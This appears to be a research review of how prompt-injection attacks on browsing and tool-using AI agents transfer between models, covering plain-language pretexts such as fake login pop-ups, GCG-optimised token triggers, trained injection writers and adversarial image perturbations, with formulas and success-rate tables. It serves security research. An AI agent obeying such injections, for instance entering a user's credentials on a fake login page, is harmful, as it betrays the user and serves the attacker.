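Three studies tested plain-language attacks on web agents across several models, but only one clearly measured the transfer of unchanged texts.

| Study | Source | Targets | Same text? | Did the page representation change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Web* | Researchers' own texts, no fixed source agent | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser Use | Sometimes reworded | No |
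| *MUZZLE* | Each victim agent | Three models in Browser Use; GPT-4o in Browser Use and Agent-E | No, rewritten for each victim | No, both frameworks combine page structure and screenshots |
| *LoginTrap* | GPT-4o | Four models in Browser Use; GPT-4o in three frameworks | Yes | Not between models, but probably between frameworks |

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, built a travel site and posted comments that disguised the attacker's request as help with the user's task. In Browser Use, they ran each type of attack 20 times on each model. Attacks that sent the agent to another site or stopped it from working succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, and attacks that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%.

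The simpler attacks more often worked on different models with identical wording, while the more complex ones sometimes needed slight rephrasing. For instance, a fake system label was particularly effective against GPT-4o. These success rates therefore show that the pretext transferred between models, but they overstate how well the exact wording transferred.

Shapira and colleagues attacked four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, which read pages from screenshots. They demonstrated different attacks on different agents, so the results don't show whether one injection would have worked on all four. Operator seemed less likely to raise a warning when an injection was phrased as a recommendation rather than an order, which suggests that wording could affect transfer even when the request stays the same.

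Syros, Rose and colleagues automated the whole process in *MUZZLE*. Their system watches an agent do an ordinary task, picks a place on the page that the agent is likely to read, and rewrites the injection until the agent's own model starts to follow it. If the full attack fails, the system tries new wording or a new place.

Three attacks were run five times each against three models on a test forum. GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 runs but completed it in only seven. GPT-4.1 adopted it in ten runs and Qwen3-VL-32B in nine, and both completed it in all of those runs. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but the pattern fits Syros and colleagues' observation that GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through an attack. An injection that gets GPT-4o to adopt the attacker's goal may therefore do more damage on a model that is less likely to return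 to the user's task.

The agent framework seemed to have a similar effect. With GPT-4o on a code-hosting site, attacks succeeded in 3 of 15 runs in Browser Use and 7 of 15 in Agent-E. In Agent-E, one model plans and another operates the browser. The planning model receives only the success or failure of each step, so it can't detect when the other model has deviated from the task.

These results don't measure whether a given text transfers between agents, because the system wrote new injections for each victim. In a smaller experiment, Syros and colleagues let their system choose the place on the page but used a fixed template for the wording, and GPT-4o ignored the attack in all five runs. With tailored wording, GPT-4o took up the attacker's goal in three runs and completed it in two. Plain language evidently doesn't guarantee that a text will work on a new agent. Running the finished GPT-4o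 injections unchanged on GPT-4.1 would test transfer directly.

*LoginTrap* tested unchanged texts on new models. It placed a pop-up on copies of 80 real web pages, with a message suggesting that the visitor needed to log in to continue. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the system accepted one only if two separate GPT-4o evaluators, one of them warned to be suspicious of page instructions, both predicted that an agent would go to the login button. The study then tested the finished pop-ups on agents running GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, using 1,175 ordinary tasks.

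On average, the agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of runs and entered private information in 86%. These averages include GPT-4o, the source model, which helped write the attack. Even if GPT-4o had entered private information in every run, the other three models would have averaged about 81%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek were more likely than the other two to click the button and then fail to finish the form, so the attack worked more reliably on two new models than on GPT-4o.

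This is strong evidence that a login pretext transfers between models, but the wording may not be the only cause. The pop-up also had a working button, and buttons made a large difference in TRAP. Logging in is also normal for an agent, unlike deleting a repository. With GPT-4o in three frameworks, 84% to 94% of runs reached the fake login page, but the share that leaked information varied more, from 68% to 89%. The frameworks differed in how they read pages as well as in how they planned and acted, so the cause of that variation is uncertain.

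### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and old attacks become less effective as developers train against them. In the Gray Swan rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes 344 attacks that had already worked on it. But even if all of them had worked again, the success rate for the rest would still have been 37%, so most of the improvement is real.

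Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, tested more recent models by transferring an attacker instead of a set of texts. They trained a small language model to write injections, rewarding it whenever the target model obeyed them. Training directly against GPT-5.6 Terra failed because no attack succeeded, so the attacker received no reward. They therefore trained it first against GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, and then Terra. They tested the attacker on six other models without further training, using tool-use tasks rather than web pages.

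| Target | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (final training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against injections | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The attacker did better on three of the six new models than on the one it had trained against last. A standard fixed injection worked 3.6% of the time on the Qwen model and never on the other five. One of those five was DeepSeek, where 71% of the trained attacker's injections worked, so the failure of a familiar injection on a new model is weak evidence of resistance. No Claude model was among the targets, so these results don't show whether the attacker would work on the family that resisted best in the Gray Swan competition.

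The training stages also provide evidence on whether robust models make better sources. An attacker trained on GPT-5 nano and then directly on Terra succeeded in 1.6% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 45.0% when it also trained on Luna in between. Training first on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano cut success on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. The attacker's starting point and training tasks stayed the same, so human skill and copying can't explain the difference. Yin and colleagues conclude that each target must be hard enough to prepare the attacker for the next. Similarity between models may also contribute, since GPT-5 nano is presumably more closely related to GPT-5.6 than GPT-4o mini is. The researchers didn't test an attacker trained only on weak models against the six new targets, which would have been more direct.

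Attacks also carried over to a newer version of the same model. After extra training on Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded in 61.9% of single attempts on that version and 45.4% on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant to injections.

Transfer to a new model depended heavily on the task. The attacker had trained only on GitHub tasks. Against GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded in 48.2% of single attempts on GitHub tasks but only 2.4% on shopping tasks. Against DeepSeek, its success rate fell less, from 80.6% on GitHub tasks to 66.2% on shopping tasks.

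## Text strings optimised against one agent

An attacker who has a copy of a language model can use a program to search for an injection rather than write a persuasive notice. The program changes the text piece by piece and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to take the action the attacker wants. The result is often a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that means nothing to a person. These strings can hijack the agent they were made for in most runs, but they have usually failed on other developers' models.

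### How the search works

The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chat models. To attack a web agent, the attacker chooses an output, such as the command that clicks a particular link. The attacker then uses GCG to search for a trigger, a short run of tokens that makes this output likely when placed in the page.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask for, so the search averages over n sample requests. For request i, the model's input consists of some text a_i, then the trigger t, then more text b_i. If y is the output the attacker wants, the search tries to minimise

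L(t) = −(1/n) × [log p(y | a_1, t, b_1) + … + log p(y | a_n, t, b_n)]

where p is the probability that the model produces y. The logarithm favours triggers that work on every request. For example, a trigger that gives y a 90% chance on one request and 10% on another has a loss of 1.20, while one that gives it 50% on both has a loss of 0.69, although the average chance is the same.

Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, so the search swaps them one at a time. The gradient estimates how much each possible swap would reduce the loss. According to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), GCG uses these estimates only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

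GCG requires the model's weights to compute gradients, so an attacker can use it against a closed model only by optimising the trigger on an open model and hoping that it transfers.

### New requests on the same agent

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used GCG to attack a BrowserGym agent that ran Llama-3.1-8B and read the accessibility tree. They chose five real websites and gave each its own target action, such as clicking a banner advertisement on a brewery-tour site or closing the tab on Google Translate. They optimised one trigger per site on 25 user requests and tested it on 200.

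The lowest attack success rate on any site was 83%. A run counted as a success if the model's response made the software call the target command. Some failures came from requests with only one obvious action, such as clicking the site's logo. In other failures, the model began by explaining its plan instead of giving the command, which may be more common with newer models that reason at length before acting.

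A trigger that also had to work on unfamiliar pages did less well. Johnson and colleagues optimised a single trigger on eight login pages to make the agent send the user's login details to an attacker. It worked on seven of them. On 11 new login pages, the agent leaked the username or password on six, including three where it leaked both.

Both experiments test generalisation within one agent, because the model, framework and page representation stayed the same. Johnson and colleagues also tried their site triggers on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, without success. They give no counts for this test and do not say how well those models handled ordinary browsing. Llama 2 can take in only about 4,000 tokens, and many pages' accessibility trees are longer than that, so this limit may partly explain why the triggers failed on that model. Johnson and colleagues did not test another page representation.

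Even if a model produced exactly the intended output, the attack might fail in another framework. Several of the target outputs were commands to click an element with a particular number. Another framework might number the elements differently, so the same command would click something else or nothing.

### Hidden text written by a trained model

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) optimised injections without access to the target model's weights. It trained a small language model to write injections, first on ones that had hijacked the agent and then on both successful and failed ones. The injections are readable English, but training fits their wording to one agent.

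AdvAgent optimised its text strings against SeeAct, a hybrid agent that works in two stages. SeeAct first describes its next action from the screenshot, then uses the page's HTML to find the right element and produce the browser command (*MIRAGE*, 2026). AdvAgent hides its text in an HTML attribute that never appears on the screen, so the text can influence only the second stage.

The attack changes what the agent types into a field it was already going to use. For example, an agent asked to buy Microsoft shares might enter NVIDIA instead. An attempt succeeds if the agent enters exactly the text the attacker intended, in the right field, at a single step. The attack was trained separately on each model's responses and had an ASR of 97.5% with GPT-4V and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5. Syros and colleagues point out that the tests used frozen copies of pages, so they don't show whether a whole purchase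 would go through.

Xu and colleagues then took injections that had worked on the GPT-4V agent and changed one thing at a time. The table shows how many still worked.

| Change | Finance | Medical | Housing | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different HTML attribute | 98% | 94% | 98% | 98% | 97.0% |
| Before the target field instead of after it | 26% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 instead of GPT-4V | 0% | 60% | 4% | 8% | 18.0% |

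Nearly all the injections that originally succeeded worked again in a different attribute (first row), so their success was not luck, and the low rate on Gemini is a real loss. Of the 100 injections tested on Gemini, 25 for each type of site, 18 succeeded, 15 of them on medical sites. Injections trained on Gemini's own responses almost always worked, which suggests that it was vulnerable to different wording rather than especially resistant.

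Xu and colleagues also tested injections that GPT-4 wrote without any feedback from the agent, which worked on Gemini 28.0% of the time. Fitting the wording to GPT-4V therefore seems to have given the attacker no advantage on Gemini, although the two tests used different selections of tasks.

The 97.0% is also weak evidence about other page representations. SeeAct could read both attributes, an accessible label and an element's `id`, in the HTML. An accessibility tree would normally include the label but not the `id`.

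AdvAgent has been less effective against newer models. In *Genesis*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran it against SeeAct and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. The success rates were 43.6% with GPT-4o, 35.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.0% with GPT-5.

Genesis keeps a library of attack strategies and uses it to write new injections for each target. Against GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 55.3% with a library built on GPT-5, slightly higher than with one built on GPT-4o itself (53.0%) and well above the rate with no library (44.5%). The benefit was smaller in the other direction. Against GPT-5, the rate was 21.5% with GPT-4o's library, 24.0% with GPT-5's own and 19.3% with none. General strategies evidently carried over between these models, at least in part, which is a different result from reusing the same text.

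### What the optimised tokens contribute

Two 2026 studies help separate the effect of the exact tokens from the effect of the readable text around them. Both used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents call software tools for office work, banking, travel and workplace chat.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, a language model writes readable injections and revises them based on the target's responses. Their GCG injections stated the attacker's goal in plain language, with 15 optimised tokens on each side. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in about 45% of runs and GCG in about 24%. They conclude that the meaning and structure of an injection matter more than its exact tokens.

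That conclusion depends on having a capable model, here GPT-5, write the TAP injections. When the weaker GPT-5 mini wrote injections meant to work across many tasks, TAP's attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, below GCG's 24.1%.

Gradients added little in two comparisons with random search. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's suggested swaps with random ones, the ASR on two of the four AgentDojo settings was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Llama 2, with 42% for random search and 45% for GCG. A search can therefore do without gradients, which makes it easier to optimise one string against several models with different tokenisers. Not every random string works, however, because both searches still tested each candidate on the model and kept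 the best.

Hofer and colleagues measured transfer by testing GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time on seven other models. Some injections were optimised for a single task and others for a varied set of tasks.

| Target | Fitted to one task | Fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
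| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

Injections optimised on many tasks worked less often than single-task injections on the source model, the one they were optimised against, but worked better on every target model for which an exact figure is available. On Qwen3-32B, they kept 76% of their source success rate, compared with 40% for single-task injections. Optimising across varied tasks seems to have made the injections less dependent on the details of one model, though mostly within the same model family.

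It is unclear how much of the transfer within the Qwen family came from the optimised tokens, because every injection also contained a plain instruction. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone worked in about 25% of workplace-chat runs and 20% of banking runs. Testing the instruction alone on the larger Qwen models, with the same tasks, would show what the optimised tokens added.

Hofer and colleagues did not test whether TAP's readable injections transferred, so their study can't show that readable text transfers better than optimised tokens. It does give reason to expect transfer problems with both. Commands that falsely claimed to come from an authority often worked on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like ordinary document content or a necessary step in the user's task.

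### A fixed goal or a new task

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model by trial and error to write short suffixes for injections. Their system, AutoInject, attaches each suffix to a fixed, readable instruction. They trained suffixes against GPT-5 nano on banking tasks and reused them unchanged in two tests. The first test kept the same attacker's goal across 16 banking requests. The second used eight combinations of user request and attacker goal, drawn from all four AgentDojo settings.

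| Target | Fixed goal | New tasks and goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (source) | Not reported | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

Every model with results in both tests was hijacked more often in the second, even though it sounds harder. This is most likely because some of the second test's attacker goals were easier, since the two tests shared few cases. The rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's hijack rate from 1.7% to 55.8% therefore doesn't show that suffixes transfer better to new tasks than to a fixed goal.

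In the second test, the suffixes also worked better on all four new models than on the model they were trained against. Chen and colleagues suggest that the suffixes exploit weaknesses shared across production models, but the new models may instead have been more vulnerable to the readable instruction.

The paper's main text and appendix name different templates for that instruction. Across the full benchmark, one template without a suffix succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 3.2% of cases and the other in 22.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.5% and 23.6%. Testing the template actually used, without a suffix, on the same transfer cases would show how much the suffix contributed.

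Optimised triggers may transfer better when they steer a model's reasoning instead of its final command. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) optimises triggers that make an agent begin its reasoning with a phrase related to the attack, and reports that they transfer across target models. But the attacker in this study also supplies a malicious tool, with a plain-language description of when to use it. An ordinary website user can't add tools to a visitor's agent.

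### From tool calls to browser actions

In AgentDojo, as in a text-only web agent, the model reads untrusted text and returns a structured command. The finding that optimised strings transfer better within a model family than outside it should therefore be relevant to browsing agents, as should the need to test the readable part of an injection separately. The success rates are less likely to carry over.

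An agent can send an email with a single tool call that includes the recipient and message. In a browser, sending the same email might take several clicks and some typing, and the first click may open a page that doesn't contain the trigger. The agent could then return to the user's task. Johnson and colleagues suggest chaining triggers across pages, but they tested each trigger only on its own.

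Hofer and colleagues got a higher attack success rate (ASR) when they used GCG to make the agent state plainly that it would carry out the goal (about 13%) than when they used it to make the agent output the exact tool command (about 5%). Strings optimised for the plain statement might also transfer better between browser frameworks, because the statement isn't tied to one framework's commands, but this wasn't tested.

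### How a new agent can break a string

Tokenisers differ, so a new model may not receive the token sequence that the search found. For example, one tokeniser might split "unlockable" into "un", "lock" and "able", and another into "unlock" and "able".

Different tokenisers split optimised strings more similarly than the differences between their vocabularies suggest. Nurlanov and colleagues compared six tokenisers and found that, on average, 49% of one's vocabulary also appeared in another's. Yet when a second tokeniser split strings optimised on a single model, 81% of the tokens stayed the same. For strings optimised on several models, the figure was only slightly higher, at 84%.

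Matching tokens also don't guarantee success. With up to 20 tries per request, jailbreak strings optimised on Qwen-7B worked for 70.7% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 9.8% on GPT-4 Turbo. The two GPT models share a tokeniser, which split the strings almost exactly as Qwen's did, so the difference must come from something else, most likely the models' training.

Even when the model stays the same, a framework can change a string as it turns a page into text, for example by adding quotation marks, escaping special characters or merging spaces. Hofer and colleagues guarded against some of these changes by using only printable standard characters and rejecting token sequences that changed when converted to text and back. That check used the source model's tokeniser, so it did not protect against a change of tokeniser.

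A new page representation also changes what comes before and after the string. AdvAgent's results on finance sites show how much position can matter. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found a similar effect with jailbreaks. For strings optimised to go before the user's request, allowing other positions raised the ASR on the model Vicuna from 83% to 99%. A string that fails on a new agent might have worked elsewhere in the input, so tests at one fixed position can underestimate transfer.

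If a framework truncates a long page in the middle of a trigger, the model receives only part of a sequence that was optimised as a whole, so the attack may fail. A readable notice may still make sense without its last few words.

Reading from a screenshot is probably the largest change. The model's image encoder turns patches of the picture into numerical representations without the text tokeniser, so the optimised sequence never enters the model as text tokens. The model may still read the characters, but they may not have the same effect. Text recognition software would turn the string back into text, but one misread character could change its tokens.

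Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested their injections as visible text on a screenshot-only agent. Such a test would require printing the string on the page and first checking that the model could copy it correctly.

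## Images and pixels optimised against one agent

An attacker can put an injection in an image as legible words or as slight pixel changes. Legible words keep their meaning for any model that can read text in images. Pixel changes make one model's vision system respond as the attacker wants, while people see an ordinary product photo. Like optimised text strings, these changes depend on the internals of the model they were optimised against.

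Pixel changes can't affect an agent that receives only text unless it uses a captioning model. Some agents use one to describe each image in words and add the description to the page text. An altered image can then produce a false caption that contains the attacker's instruction.

### Small changes under a limit

Researchers call a set of pixel changes a perturbation. Let x be the screenshot, q the user's request and any other text, and y the output the attacker wants, such as a click on a particular product. The search looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

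L(δ) = −log p(y | q, x + δ), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Studies often set it to 16 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. At each step, it uses the gradient to change every colour value slightly to reduce the loss, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. It can follow the gradient directly because colour values can change in small steps, whereas GCG has to swap whole tokens and test the results. Like GCG, it requires the model's weights.

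Attacks succeed more often when the limit is higher. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered single product photos so that shopping agents would choose them. On retail sites, the attack success rate (ASR) was 73.2% with a limit of 8 levels, 93.8% with 16 and 98.9% with 32. The ASR was also higher for larger photos. With the limit at 16, it was 62.8% when the photo filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%.

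### Between the page and the model's input

An attacker who controls a page doesn't control the screenshot. The browser draws the page for a particular screen size, the computer converts its colours to suit the monitor, and the agent's software may shrink or compress the result. The model then resizes the image. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds the width and height to multiples of 28 pixels. Each step changes pixel values, so it can disrupt a perturbation, which is made up only of small differences in those values.

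In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) treat a screenshot as the page's pixels after conversion by the monitor's colour profile. This conversion has no gradient that the attack's search can use, so they trained a neural network for each monitor to imitate it. They also replaced the model's resizing step with a version that has a gradient. The search could then work backwards from the model's output to the pixels on the page.

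The test covered 712 pages and five open models: UI-TARS 7B, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma 3 4B. An attack counted as successful if the model returned a click on exactly the coordinates the attacker had chosen, usually a random point on the screen. The attack succeeded between 96% and 98% of the time on every model. The best attack with a visible text pop-up succeeded between 6% and 35% of the time, depending on the model.

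For comparison, Wang and colleagues also optimised perturbations directly on the screenshot and then added them to the page. These never succeeded on any of the five models. A perturbation can therefore fail completely, even on the model it was optimised against, just because the search ignored the colour conversion.

Most of the tests used a single monitor. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues optimised each perturbation for several monitors at once, chosen from three real and two simulated ones, and the attack success rate fell only slightly. They tested each perturbation on the same monitors they had optimised it for, so the experiment shows only that one perturbation can work on several known monitors, which is easier than working on an unknown one.

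The researchers never tested a perturbation on a model other than the one it was optimised against. Each of the five high success rates comes from a separate search against the model being attacked, and they say they lacked the computing power to optimise for transfer to closed models. The attacker also needs control of the page's code, because a script has to redraw the page with the altered pixels. A seller or forum user wouldn't normally have that control.

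Other perturbations have survived heavier distortion. When Han and colleagues compressed the images on a page as JPEGs, their attack's success rate fell from 91.9% to 75.2%, and blurring reduced it to 82.5%. Their attack only had to make the agent choose one item from a list, which probably leaves more room for error than an exact pair of coordinates. *MIRAGE*, which placed altered images in advertising slots, reports a lower success rate at other screen resolutions but gives no figures.

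### When a captioner reads the image

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an early study of web agents, showed that the success of an altered image depends heavily on the components around the main model. Its benchmark, VisualWebArena-Adv, has 200 tasks on a classifieds site, a shop and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user who can alter one image, such as the photo in their own listing, and that image fills less than 5% of the screenshot. Each run starts on the page with the altered image, so the agent always encounters it.

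Some agents in VisualWebArena use a small captioning model whose weights are public, so an attacker can optimise an image until the model captions it with a sentence the attacker chose. The agent's main model, here GPT-4o, then receives that sentence as text.

Without an open captioner, the attacker needs a substitute for GPT-4o's vision system. Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, an open model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They searched for the perturbation that maximised

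Σ [cos(image x + δ, text z) − cos(image x + δ, text z⁻)]

where the sum runs over the four CLIP models, z is the attacker's text, z⁻ is text the attacker wants the image not to match, and cos measures the similarity between CLIP's representations of the two. They then tried the image on GPT-4o without changing it.

| Attack on the GPT-4o agent | Captions that carried the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
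| Visible text, for comparison | Not applicable | 40% |
| Image optimised on the open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Image optimised on CLIP; GPT-4o writes the captions | 38% | 19% |
| Image optimised on CLIP; no captions | Not applicable | 10% |

The two attacks through captions differ mainly in how often the captions carried the attack. Only 38% of GPT-4o's own captions did, compared with 92% of the open captioner's. Dividing each attack success rate by these shares suggests that the agent carried out the attack about half the time after an adversarial caption from GPT-4o and a third of the time after one from the open captioner. The GPT-4o figure may overstate how often the agent obeyed the caption, because GPT-4o also saw the altered image in the screenshot.

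A shared captioner also makes an attack easier to transfer. The search doesn't use the main model, so the same image can produce the same caption in any agent with that captioner, even if its main model reads only text. Changing the main model from GPT-4V to GPT-4o reduced the captioner attack's success rate from 67% of tasks to 31%.

The drop from 19% to 10% without captions probably reflects how small the image was in the screenshot. In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues varied the width of the altered image and of the larger picture around it. The attack succeeded 55% of the time with a 256-pixel image in a 512-pixel picture, and 29% of the time with a 128-pixel image in a 2,048-pixel picture. Adding text that described the original image cut these rates to 38% and 13%. A product page normally has such text in the product's name and description.

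### From one model to another

*MIRAGE* tested transfer more directly. Its attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls a region of about 300 by 300 pixels on an otherwise trustworthy page. The method alters this region with an image generator and adds small changes to the region's darkest pixels. The tests used saved screenshots of real websites and covered 163 tasks.

Most of the tests ran on SeeAct, the two-step agent that AdvAgent also attacked. *MIRAGE* scores the steps separately, reporting how often an agent chose the attacker's action and how often it then also located the right element in the page's HTML.

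| Agent and model | Chose the action | Chose it and located the element |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw with Browser Use, Qwen2.5-VL | One step only | 98.5% |

An attack can make an agent choose the attacker's action but still fail because the agent doesn't locate the right element. In *MIRAGE*'s reproduction of WebInject, the Phi-4 agent chose the attacker's action in 81.6% of tasks but located the right element in only 17.2%.

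The next table gives results for images optimised on one model and shown to another. All figures use the stricter second score. The last column gives the success of two plain-text injections written visibly in the same region of the page, one a bare instruction and the other an instruction to ignore the context.

| Source → target | *MIRAGE* on source | *MIRAGE* on target | WebInject reproduction on target | Visible text on target |
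|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL → Llama 3.2 | 95.6% | 9.4% | 7.3% | 8.6%, 7.9% |
| Llama 3.2 → Phi-4 | 70.2% | 14.6% | 1.8% | 3.7%, 4.3% |
| Phi-4 → Qwen2.5-VL | 97.2% | 8.4% | 3.7% | 16.0%, 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL → LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.0%, 4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 → GPT-5.4 | 90.4% | 8.4% | 2.6% | 13.5%, 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 13.2% | 1.6% | 5.5%, 12.3% |
| Average | 89.9% | 10.5% | 4.1% | 8.9%, 9.7% |

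The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on its source model but only about 10% of the time on other models, slightly more often than a simple written sentence. On Qwen2.5-VL, both of the sentences tested did much better than the transferred image. The image's main advantage is that people are less likely to notice it. When 30 participants compared pairs of screenshots, they picked the *MIRAGE* version as the malicious one in only 22 of 300 comparisons. The method used one source model at a time and was not designed for transfer, so these figures don't show the best an attacker could do.

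Han and colleagues compared transfer within and between model families. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. They used 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, and kept only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without an attack, so the baseline success rate is zero.

The agents in Han and colleagues' study choose from a numbered or lettered list, and the attacker's item can have a different label each time the page loads. A perturbation that always produces "click 3" may therefore select somebody else's item. Han and colleagues rearranged the page while searching for a perturbation and updated the target label each time. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer decide the click, and optimised the perturbation for only those words. This raised the average attack success rate from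 70.4% to 91.9%. On page layouts not used in the search, the rate fell by 2 to 8 percentage points.

The perturbations also led to completed purchases and bookings. With SeeAct, agents clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs and finished the whole task with it in 86.9%. Most of the failures after the click came from login pages, pop-ups and loading errors.

| Source | Target | ASR on target |
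|---|---|---|
| **Related models** | | |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| **Different families** | | |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |

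(The paper calls the second group "cross-framework", but it changed the model rather than the agent's software.)

The attack probably transferred between related models because they largely share a vision system and image processing. An attacker with an open model could therefore threaten agents that run a newer version or a close variant of it. Attacks between families usually failed. They still made the attacker's command more likely on all four targets, but apparently not by enough to change the click.

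### Evidence from outside web agents

A large study of chat models had already found much the same pattern. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models answer harmful requests and tested them on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the models they were optimised against but transferred little or not at all to others, even those with the same vision system or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

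Only near-copies of the source were vulnerable. When two models started from identical weights and one received some additional training data, harmful answers on the target rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. Transfer also faded as a single model continued training, and after two more passes through the same data the image had little effect. An image optimised against eight very similar models worked almost perfectly on a ninth, except when the ninth was a model that had the same starting weights but went through an extra training stage. None of the images transferred to that model.

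*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) used GCG to make text jailbreaks for 16 models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. Some of these jailbreaks transferred, so differences between the models can't be the only reason images transfer poorly.

Several 2026 papers report much better results with images. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, argue that earlier images were overfitted to the source model. They report strong transfer after transforming the image during the search and aiming for a general meaning instead of an exact sentence. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also attributes the problem to overfitting, in its case from optimising against only the final layer of the source model. In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large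 Language Models* (2026), image jailbreaks optimised on open models succeeded 68.9% of the time on Gemini, according to an automated judge.

Other papers test attacks meant to make a model mistake one picture for another. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) shows how they usually measure success. The target model describes both the altered picture and the picture it is meant to resemble, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.5 counted as a success. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 66.7% across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three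 commercial models all described an altered photo of a panda as a dog.

These results do matter for attacks that only need to give the agent a false impression. If a user asks for a poster of a dog, a seller may get the sale by altering the image of a panda poster so that the agent sees a dog. VisualWebArena-Adv includes such goals, including making an agent believe that a product has a different colour or material. But a model that describes one altered picture wrongly might not make the same mistake when that picture is a thumbnail in a screenshot, next to a correct product name. Wu and colleagues' simulation suggests that both the small size and the text would help the agent avoid the mistake.

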